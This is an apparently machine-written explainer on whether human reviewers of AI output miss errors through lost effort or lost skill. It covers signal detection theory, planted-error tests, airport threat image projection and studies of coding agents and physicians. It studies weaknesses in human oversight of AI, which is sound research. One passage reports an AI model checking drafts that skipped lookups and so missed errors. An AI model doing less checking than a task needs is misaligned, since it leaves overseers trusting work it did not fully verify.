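# Telling lost effort from lost skill in people who review AI output

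## Why a falling catch rate has two explanations

Organisations increasingly give work to AI systems and ask people to check the results. A programmer reads code that an AI agent wrote and merges it or sends it back. A doctor looks at an image on which software has marked suspicious spots. A *reviewer* is a person who judges AI output, or judges cases with AI advice, and can accept or reject what the AI provides. Reviewers add little when the AI is right, so most of their value comes when it is wrong. The usual measure of that value is the *catch rate*, the share of real errors that the reviewer flags.

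Catch rates tend to fall as reviewers work longer with an accurate system. Some reviewers have stopped looking for errors they could still find, while others still look but no longer see them. Both lead to approved errors, but they call for different remedies. Researchers test which is happening by planting errors, paying reviewers to try harder, switching the AI off for a while, timing each decision and tracking where people look.

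You can seldom measure a catch rate in ordinary work, because somebody has to know which items contained errors, but you can count approvals. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and their line-by-line comments dropped by 22%.

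That may be a decline in scrutiny, but the study did not measure how good the code was, and all four of the agents it analysed separately received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The comparison with human-written code is more telling. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human changes fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent changes rose from 30.7% to 41.7% by July. If reviewers had lost the ability to spot bad changes, they should have approved more of their colleagues' work too, but they approved less. So the change is probably in how reviewers treat agents, although the comparison covers the whole pool of reviewers and does not track individuals.

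### Effort withdrawal and skill loss

*Effort withdrawal* means that the reviewer could still find the error but does not make the effort to look for it. *Skill loss* means that the reviewer once would have caught the error but would now miss it even when trying fully. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer would do if they tried fully, which nobody observes in ordinary work. Skill loss also requires that the reviewer once had the skill, and a new hire who learned the job with an AI at hand may never have had it.

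*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about operators of automated industrial plants, describes both lost skill and lost effort. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", because physical skills deteriorate without use and people readily retrieve only the knowledge they use often. She also held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The classic way to force their attention was to make them keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She drew on earlier studies and plant practice and ran no experiment. Her argument did not require her to say how much of a given operator's failure came from lost skill and how much from lost effort.

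In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described becoming "more mindless" when rushing, and another would not use the AI's answer directly on high-priority work. Repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. These reports are decent evidence that people sometimes put in less effort, but they are not evidence against skill loss, because someone who has stopped noticing a whole class of errors can't report it.

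Reviewers can also have sensible reasons, rather than laziness, for putting in less effort. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of AI drafts who uses a warning sign in each draft to estimate the chance of an error, then decides how closely to look. Every minute on one draft delays the tasks behind it. Reviewers in the model become choosier when their time is scarce and examine more drafts when errors do more harm. As an invented example, suppose a missed error causes 100 minutes of rework, and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. If one draft in ten contains an error, a check saves eight minutes of rework on average and is worth doing. If the AI improves until one draft in fifty contains an error, the same check saves only 1.6 minutes, so a sensible reviewer skips it.

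This weakens one inference in *Habituation at the Gate*. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their data: reviewers rationally came to trust the agents, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they gradually began approving by reflex. They favour reflex because, they argue, reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting as deeply as before. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less. The fall in comments is therefore consistent with either a deliberate or a reflexive reduction in effort.

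The distinction between effort and skill matters because each needs a different remedy. Incentives, higher stakes or a lighter workload can bring back effort, but they don't help a reviewer who cannot see the error, who might just flag more items at random. Practice and retraining can rebuild skill, but they don't restore effort in an expert who is bored.

Lost effort and lost skill also recover at very different speeds. A reviewer who has only stopped looking can start again on the day the AI fails, but lost skill takes time to rebuild. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem with hypothetical rates. Suppose a team needs a capability of 1, in some unit, to catch enough errors without its automated checker. It loses 10% of its capability each period, and new training first takes effect four periods after the checker fails. A team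 that starts at 1 drops to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73 while it waits. To get through the gap, it would have had to start at about 1.37. An organisation that mistakes skill loss for low effort will find out about the gap when the checker fails, too late to train for it.

Lost effort and lost skill probably occur together. If skill depends on use, a reviewer who stops looking today will be worse at looking next year, so the sensible question is how much of each a given group suffers from. Reporters tend to skip that question. Endoscopists in Poland detected fewer growths without AI after AI had entered their clinics. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) presents this as eroded ability, but the phrase it quotes from the researchers, "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible", describes lost effort at least as well.

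### Other reasons to catch less

With the same effort and ability, a reviewer can still flag fewer errors if they demand more evidence before flagging anything. This *stricter criterion* is a natural response to an accurate AI. When errors are rare, more of the reviewer's suspicions turn out to be unfounded and each false flag takes up someone's time, so the reviewer learns to let doubtful items go.

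*Deference* to the AI has a large literature. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and described two overlapping problems. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is a tendency to go along with an imperfect decision aid. It leads to omission errors, where the person misses a problem that the aid did not flag, and commission errors, where the person follows wrong advice. Both problems occurred in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author review of AI in clinical diagnosis, included a trial in which erroneous model advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

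These findings make it risky to read a low catch rate as lost skill, because experts whose skills are intact also defer to the AI. They also make it less clear what counts as lost effort. A reviewer who never opened the file because the AI had cleared it has withdrawn effort, but one who opened it, saw something odd and decided that the AI must know better has in effect raised the criterion for contradicting the AI. If competing tasks drive complacency, removing some of them may help more than a bonus.

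Reviewers can also lose track of the situation. Bainbridge noticed that plant operators who ran the process by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had that time and must decide on minimal information. The same can happen to someone asked to approve the fortieth step of an AI agent's job without having followed the first thirty-nine. That reviewer may be skilled and trying hard, and may need only ten minutes with the history. Gan and Gan distinguish the expert who has not followed the current situation from the reviewer who defers to the aid and the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated.

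*Fatigue* sets in over minutes. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950 to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Fatigue differs from withdrawn effort because it affects motivated people too, and from lost skill because rest reverses it. It can lower the average catch rate of anyone whose review sessions have grown longer.

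The last rival explanation is *harder cases*, in which the reviewer hasn't changed. Bainbridge complained that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not think how to automate. Similarly, when an AI improves, the errors that remain can be the ones that are harder to catch. Suppose half of an AI's errors are glaring and a reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and the reviewer catches 65%. The overall catch rate is 80%. If the next version stops making the glaring errors, the catch rate drops to 65%, even though the reviewer is as diligent and able as before.

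### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate alone is a poor measure even of one reviewer on one day, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. We also need the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, uses both rates to calculate one number for how well a person tells errors from correct items and another for how readily they flag items.

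The theory assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions form two equally wide bell curves, one for correct items and one, centred higher, for errors. The curves overlap because some correct items look odd and some errors look fine. The reviewer flags every item whose impression exceeds some cutoff. *Sensitivity* (d') is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion* (c) is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres.

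Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which that proportion of the area lies. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(50%) is 0. z(80%) is about 0.84, and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct items. A c of 0 puts the cutoff midway, and a positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

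These formulas are known to be unreliable when false alarms are rare, which matters a good deal for reviewers of accurate systems. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a fall in detections can come from lower sensitivity or a changed criterion, and that commonly used tasks produce too few false alarms to compute either reliably. A stricter criterion should reduce both catches and false alarms. If false alarms are already near zero, only catches drop, and the formula gives a lower d' even though the reviewer's sensitivity has not changed.

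*The vigilance decrement*, a review, describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues in which participants had to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named commonplace objects. For a second group, some of the other words were lures, creatures without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When all responses were analyzed together, sensitivity seemed to decline over time in both groups. When the researchers analyzed only responses to the targets and the lures, participants still shifted to a stricter criterion, but the decline in sensitivity disappeared. A test of people who review AI output therefore needs some correct items that look wrong.

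### One pair of rates, several possible reviewers

The formulas also assume that the reviewer looked at every item, and this is the assumption that effort withdrawal breaks. The simplest repair is to add one more quantity, the *share inspected*, written e: the fraction of items that the reviewer actually examines and does not simply approve. Items outside that share produce no catches and no false alarms. So

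observed catch rate = e × catch rate on inspected items

observed false-alarm rate = e × false-alarm rate on inspected items

and the rates on inspected items depend in turn on d' and c.

A hypothetical reviewer at first inspects everything, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. That gives a d' of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and a c of about 0.22. After a year with the AI, the reviewer catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 6.25% of correct items. The new rates give a d' of about 1.53, so an analyst may well report that the reviewer's ability has declined.

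Perhaps it has. But suppose instead that the reviewer's ability and criterion have not moved, and that they now inspect only 62.5% of items and approve the rest unread. They catch 80% of the errors in the part they inspect, and 0.625 × 80% is 50%. They wrongly flag 10% of the correct items there, and 0.625 × 10% is 6.25%. The figures match exactly. Mixtures fit as well:

| Share inspected (e) | Catch rate on inspected items | False-alarm rate on inspected items | d' | c |
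|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 7.8% | 1.74 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 50% | 6.25% | 1.53 | 0.77 |

Every row produces an overall catch rate of 50% and an overall false-alarm rate of 6.25%. In the top row the reviewer has lost effort but no skill, in the bottom row the reviewer looks at everything but has lost skill, and in the middle row the reviewer has lost some of each. Infinitely many combinations between the top and bottom rows give the same two rates. So do some with a share below 62.5%, in which the reviewer has become more skilled but puts in much less effort.

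If only one thing could change at a time, the false-alarm rate would be enough to identify the cause. Starting from the same reviewer, a drop in the catch rate to 50% through less inspection alone lowers the false-alarm rate to 6.25%. A stricter criterion alone lowers it to about 1.7%, while lower sensitivity alone, with c fixed at 0.22, raises it to about 33%. The observed 6.25% therefore rules out the other two single-change explanations. One could argue on grounds of parsimony that it also favours effort withdrawal, which needs one change where the bottom row of the table needs two.

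That argument carries only a little weight. Several of the rival explanations above also make the criterion stricter, and reviewers who are losing skill have an obvious reason to hesitate before overruling an AI that is nearly always right. We should therefore expect skill loss in this setting to both lower sensitivity and make the criterion stricter.

Sampling error is a further problem. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct items measures d' with a standard error of about 0.25, so with two such tests it would be hard to establish even that d' had dropped from 2.12 to 1.53. More data would fix this but would not resolve the ambiguity, because the rows of the table agree to the last decimal place.

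The uninspected share resembles what researchers on vigilance, the capacity to stay alert through long uneventful watches, call the lapse rate. They estimate it by varying how obvious the signal is and plotting detections against obviousness. Lower sensitivity makes that curve less steep, while lapses lower its maximum because inattentive observers miss even obvious signals. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, which used pairs of small visual probes at varying distances from each other, reports changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate during the task, but not in sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary that reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task, also attributes the decline to criterion and lapses. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a related argument, that motivation and effort lead people to adopt a stricter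 criterion and that this explains much of the apparent loss of sensitivity. This work shows that detection rates can fall a long way without a loss of ability. But it covers decline within a single task that requires little expertise, so it cannot show how a year of working with an AI affects a trained reviewer.

The share-inspected model also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it treats inspection as all or nothing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described skimming summaries as well as approving commands without examining them. A reviewer who skims every item has a share inspected of 100% and a low d', and so lands in the bottom row of the table even though their skill hasn't changed. The d' computed from a reviewer's decisions measures the sensitivity they exercised that day, which equals the sensitivity they are capable of only if they were trying.

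Two observed rates give two equations with three unknowns: the share inspected, the sensitivity and the criterion. Refining the formulas cannot solve this. Estimating all three requires either a manipulation that changes one unknown while the others stay fixed, or a separate measurement of one of them.

Planted errors are known errors that a tester puts into the reviewer's work on purpose, which gives the count of real errors needed to calculate a catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls missed planted errors "direct evidence of degraded judgement". They do show degradation, but they don't show whether the reviewer looked. Restoring incentives gives the reviewer more reason to try over a period too short for skill to change, so any recovery in the catch rate comes from effort. The recovery share is this recovery as a fraction of the gap between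 reviewers who have worked with the AI and similar reviewers who have not. In an unassisted block, the reviewer judges a set of cases with the AI switched off, so there is no advice to defer to. Response times put a rough ceiling on the work behind each decision, since a reviewer can't read three hundred lines of code in four seconds. Eye movements come closest to a direct measure of the share inspected, because they record which parts of an item the reviewer looked at before approving it.

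## Planting known errors and counting how many are caught

People in other fields used planted errors long before anyone reviewed AI output. Gan and Gan mention software engineers, who deliberately put faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them, and American nuclear reactor operators, who must practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

The tester first chooses the *error classes*, the kinds of mistake that reviewers are supposed to catch, such as a wrong dose in a letter to a patient or a missing permission check in a piece of code. Gan and Gan advise taking them from whatever the organisation requires its reviewers to detect, because the result holds only for the classes in the test. The tester then collects cases that someone independent has verified, plants a known error in some of them and shuffles them all. Reviewers work through the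 set without knowing which cases contain errors, and ideally without knowing that a test is running. The catch rate is the share of planted errors they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases they flag.

Planting the errors takes most of the work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, is a careful example, though it did not test people. It used four types of error (general, mathematical, numerical and citation), each at three grades of subtlety, which makes twelve errors per paper. A single copy with twelve errors would look unlike a typical real paper, so the benchmark spread them over three copies and kept a fourth clean. It checked every edit mechanically and retried those that failed. Fifteen astrophysics papers and fifteen machine-learning papers yielded 357 errors, three short of the full 360 because one astrophysics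 paper had too few equations to hold the mathematical ones.

The grades of subtlety help separate lost effort from lost skill. If a competent reviewer misses an error that anyone who read the passage would notice, they probably did not read the passage. If they miss only subtle errors, the cause is less clear. The designers warn that their grades are comparable only within one type of error, so a "blatant" citation error may be harder to find than a "blatant" arithmetical one.

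### Why some cases must be clean

Clean cases, which contain no planted errors, are needed to measure the false-alarm rate. Without them, a reviewer who rejects everything looks perfect. If 20 of 100 cases contain planted errors, a reviewer who decides by coin toss catches about 10 of them, and so does a careful reviewer who finds half the errors and rejects almost nothing else. The two differ on the 80 clean cases, where the coin-tosser rejects about 40 and the careful reviewer perhaps four.

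Without error-free items in the test, a change in how readily reviewers flag work can also look like a change in ability. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, reviewers of fixed ability detect 50.0% of errors when they wrongly flag 5% of correct items, and 78.9% when they wrongly flag 20%. If a company planted errors before and after a stern memo about quality and counted only the catches, it could report a gain of 29 percentage points even though its reviewers were no better at telling errors from correct work and were sending back four times as much correct work.

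In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives, so the system that caught 71 may be the best at identifying errors or may just be the one that flags the most problems.

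Clean cases can also contain natural errors that the people who verified them missed. If a reviewer flags one, the test would wrongly count it as a false alarm. Testers should read each apparent false alarm before counting it, particularly when the reviewers know more about the subject than the verifiers did.

### Doctors who received wrong drafts and wrong advice

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Each erroneous draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

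Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) misidentified as a stomach bug. Five of the 20 doctors flagged the ketoacidosis error.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty message without editing it, while at least 65% missed each error. So at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. They were working on the text, but a doctor can adjust a letter's tone without checking its medical content. Those who changed nothing may have read closely and seen no problem, or may not have read the draft at all.

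Lost skill seems an unlikely reason for 15 of 20 practising physicians to miss ketoacidosis, a textbook emergency, in a child. But that judgement is based on what doctors normally know. The experiment did not test it, because no group answered the same messages without a draft. It is also hard to get a false-alarm rate from the 14 sound drafts, because a doctor may edit a correct reply just to make it kinder.

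*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half served as the comparison group. Three assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

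Physicians given error-free advice had an average reasoning score of 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

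The trial gives good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. The 14-point gap doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the control group's score includes any help from the correct advice, and some physicians in the other group may have done no worse than they would have alone. Random assignment makes a difference in skill between the groups an unlikely explanation, so the gap mostly reflects deference and reduced checking. The trial doesn't test whether years of working with AI would also reduce physicians' skill.

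A follow-up gives evidence on whether the physicians could have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

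The coloured light could not have improved the physicians' medical knowledge in an afternoon, so those in the control group already had the skill to avoid at least some of their errors. But the light also indicated which recommendations were doubtful. It may have redirected the physicians' effort, made them less deferential to the AI, or given them part of the answer, and the study's design does not separate these effects.

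### Code, documents and scans

*Looks Fine to Me* followed its interviews with an experiment that used planted errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a *silent defect* in two, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task with a silent defect, the code for a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

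Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. They recognised four more but could not repair them. In another five cases they ran a test whose output exposed the defect, then misread the output. Whoever scores such a study has to decide whether those nine count as catches. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers notice problems might reasonably count the four that were recognised but not repaired. Lack of effort cannot explain the other five misses, because the participants had run a test that exposed the defect.

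Scores rose with ability. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that heavy use of agents erodes the ability to check them, because there were just 36 participants, they reported their own habits, and most were students' age and may have had little skill to lose.

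Scores also rose within a single session. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks, saw their results, and then resolved 51% in the next three. That is too little time to become a much better programmer, and they did not obviously try harder, since about 91% went beyond the mandatory check in both rounds. The clearest change was that they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. They may have learned what sort of error to expect, which is neither restored effort nor restored skill in the sense used here. The researchers caution that ordinary learning and differences between tasks may explain part of the rise.

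The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one, a spread that the pilot had not revealed. An organisation that tested reviewers with the billing defect in January and the hardest one in June would see scores fall sharply even if the reviewers had not changed. Each reviewer needs new errors every time, so the tester has to establish beforehand that the two sets are equally hard, or give half the reviewers one set first and the other half the other.

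In surveys, reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these results suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they review proposed changes from people and from AI. About 61% reported demanding more evidence for AI-authored changes, and 44% said they would block an AI's change if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19% for a person's. These answers describe intentions, but the GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved more of the agents' changes over time.

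Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions to code. Labeling a revision as written by an AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more of the incorrect revisions. Complex code takes longer to inspect and is harder to judge once inspected, so this result fits less effort and insufficient skill equally well.

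For documents, the clearest demonstration is *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts that contained either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from another company's accounts or one with transposed digits. The model could look up lines of the original statements one at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Every miss therefore came from a line that the model had not looked up, which shows reduced effort with no loss of ability. The two are harder to separate in people, who can look straight at a wrong figure and not notice it.

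In radiology, Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestions were wrong or when it missed a cancer. He classes this as a signal, meaning that it rests on one study or on a design open to confounding, such as a simulated reading session. Researchers in radiology can also count some misses without planting errors, because missed cancers often become apparent later. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 1.8 per 1,000 surfaced between screening rounds. The trial put the sensitivity of standard reading, the share of cancers it found, at 73.8%. Most reviewers of AI output work in fields where missed errors don't surface as reliably.

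### Threat image projection in airports

Airport security has the longest experience of planting targets in live work. X-ray machines for passengers' bags can run *threat image projection*, software that inserts the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the image of a real bag. A screener who spots the threat and presses the button sees a message that it was artificial, and can then look at the bag without it. A screener who misses it also gets a message. The machine logs each outcome, so supervisors can track each screener's catch rate during ordinary shifts.

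Much of this airport screening method would also suit tests of people who review AI output. The planted item cannot hurt anyone, because it was never in the bag. It appears during normal work, at the normal pace, when the screener has no particular reason to expect it. Almost no real bag contains a bomb, so ordinary bags supply the clean cases. But screeners also stop bags for other reasons, such as liquids, and counting all of those stops as false alarms would be unfair to them.

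The software draws its threats from a finite library, so a screener who has worked for years can learn to recognize the images. Its messages also give screeners practice and remind them that someone is watching. The logged catch rate therefore measures performance under regular testing and feedback, and it may overstate performance at an airport that switches the feature off.

The log alone does not show why a screener misses threats. It is more informative when compared with the same screener's score in the classroom, where the screener knows it is a test. Someone who catches similar images in the classroom but misses them on the belt has the skill. The scheme would be harder to copy for code because, unlike an overlaid image, an error in a 300-line change can't be added and removed without affecting the rest.

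### Planting the same error in grave and trivial cases

A tester can learn more from planted errors by varying how much harm a miss would do. The tester plants one class of error, such as a date comparison that is off by a day, both in code that decides when to delete customers' backups and in code that colours a calendar on an internal web page. The mistake is equally hard to see in both places, but reviewers have far more reason to look for it in the backup code. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they adjusted their checking to the stakes. One said the study's tasks "felt low stakes", so there seemed little need for much effort.

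In the share-inspected model from the previous section, the catch rate can never exceed what the reviewer would catch by inspecting everything. A high catch rate in grave cases, with few false alarms, therefore proves that the ability is there. These four reviewers are hypothetical:

| Reviewer | Inspects, grave cases | Inspects, trivial cases | Catch rate on inspected cases | Catches, grave cases | Catches, trivial cases |
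|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill intact, effort where it matters | 95% | 30% | 80% | 76% | 24% |
| Skill halved, same habits | 95% | 30% | 40% | 38% | 12% |
| Skill intact, little effort anywhere | 15% | 15% | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| Little skill, full effort | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The first reviewer needs no retraining for this class of error. The last two have identical results but need opposite remedies. The second reviewer's results are ambiguous too, because a fully skilled reviewer who inspected 47.5% of the grave cases and 15% of the trivial ones would also catch 38% and 12%. A gap between grave and trivial cases shows that effort varies with the stakes, but not that skill is intact. Low scores in grave cases don't settle whether the reviewer has lost skill or effort, so the tester then needs to give the reviewer a stronger reason to try, such as pay or personal accountability.

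The tester also has to include error-free cases at both levels of stakes. Reviewers who fear a disaster may flag anything that looks slightly odd. This looser criterion raises the catch rate in high-stakes cases, and the only sign of it is a matching rise in false alarms there.

A reviewer has to see the stakes before finding the error, otherwise the stakes can't affect the decision to look. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the draft with the gravest error told a parent that the child had a stomach bug, so a doctor skimming it would have taken it for one of the less urgent messages. The four errors ranged from a misspelt drug to a medical emergency, but each level of gravity came with a different kind of mistake, and a doctor who catches one and misses another may simply be better at spotting the kind they caught. The billing task in *Looks Fine to Me* raises the same problem. Participants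 caught 75% of its defects, but the defect was easy to spot, which is enough to explain that result whether or not the money involved made them look harder.

The stakes are probably easier to vary in live work than in a laboratory, where nobody's backups are at risk. Experimenters can describe a loss of ten hours, as *Counting the Bandages* did for its AI reviewer, but human participants know that the loss is imaginary.

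### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the *prevalence effect*, and it affects trained and motivated searchers too. When an AI becomes more accurate, that alone can lower its reviewers' catch rate, which makes test results harder to interpret.

Signal detection theory gives one reason to expect it. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and minds a miss exactly as much as a false alarm. If p is the share of items with errors, the best criterion is

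c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a reviewer with a d' of 2.12, the value from the earlier example, the formula gives these results:

| Share of items with errors (p) | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.04 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.84 | 22% | 0.2% |

This reviewer inspects every item and distinguishes errors from correct items equally well in each row, yet the catch rate falls from 86% to 22%. Real people may not follow the formula, and someone who minds misses more will flag more items. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at an error rate of 2% returns to 0, and the catch rate returns to 86%.

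Planting errors makes them more common, so the test alters the behaviour it measures. The experiments above used very high error rates. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, the 2025 trial put them in half of the recommendations that one group saw, and two thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* began with faulty code, with the fault visible in half of those. By comparison, about seven women in a thousand have a cancer to find in Swedish breast screening. If a manager plants enough errors to raise the rate from 2% to 10%, the ideal reviewer in the table catches 51% during the test and 22% in the weeks after it.

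Effort also depends on the error rate, because checking stops being worthwhile when errors are rare enough, as in the *Queue & AI* model. At the prices in *Counting the Bandages*, checking every line is worthwhile only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The AI reviewer did check more as the stated error rate rose, though not exactly as the underlying theory predicts. A human reviewer who notices that drafts are worse than usual has the same reason to check more closely.

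A high rate of planted errors is useful for testing whether reviewers can still catch errors, because it encourages them to look and makes them more willing to flag a suspected error. It is misleading for estimating how many errors they miss in ordinary work, because it makes the miss rate look lower than it is. Planting errors at the natural rate avoids this problem but requires many more items. At a 2% rate, for example, a test with 100 planted errors needs 5,000 items. Comparing reviewers who have worked with the AI to reviewers who haven't requires at least the same error rate for both groups. Even then, the first group may need stronger evidence before flagging an error, a habit learned on the job.

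### Recognised plants, missing classes and real harm

Reviewers can also notice that they are being tested. After seeing the first-round results, one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. A planted error can stand out by its style, for instance when a person has edited one sentence of an AI-written text. Asking the AI to write the faulty version helps with this. Reviewers who compare notes will also soon know that a test is running, and little helps with that except planting errors all year round, so that a test is nothing unusual.

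Discovering one error may make a reviewer more alert for a short time. When a silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they resolved one of 11. The researchers call this pattern suggestive, because the second group had only six people and, over the whole experiment, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If the pattern holds, a tester who plants several errors close together and reveals each one will be measuring reviewers when they are unusually alert.

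The choice of error classes limits every result. Seven of the 100 errors in the benchmark by Litvak escaped all the AI systems, and all seven were omissions, where the tester had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, since a missing warning leaves nothing odd on the page. Medical Economics describes the ketoacidosis draft as an omission too. A tester who plants only wrong numbers, which are easy to make and score, could report excellent catch rates for reviewers who miss every omitted safeguard. Skill can fade for one class of error and survive for another. It may well fade first for the rarest classes, which a tester is most likely to leave out. Neither Litvak nor *Auditing AI peer reviewers* claims that its planted errors match the mix in real papers.

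Live planting can also do harm when the reviewer misses the error. A tester who puts a bug into a real change must keep a list of every plant and stop each one between approval and release, before a colleague builds something on top of it. A reviewer who does find the bug has spent an hour on a fault that the tester created. In medicine the risk is usually unacceptable, because a patient could take the wrong dose if nobody intercepts a letter containing a planted error. Biro and colleagues therefore used a simulation, and Qazi and colleagues used invented cases. The doctors in those studies knew that a miss would not harm a patient, so they had much less reason to look hard, and it is difficult to tell from their misses alone what they would have caught in their own clinics.

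## Raising the reviewer's incentives and measuring recovery

When a reviewer misses planted errors even in serious cases, a tester can offer a bonus just before the next test and see whether the catch rate rises. The offer can make someone look harder within seconds, but it can't teach a radiologist to see a faint shadow that quickly. If the catch rate jumps right away and false alarms don't, the reviewer already had the skill to catch those additional errors.

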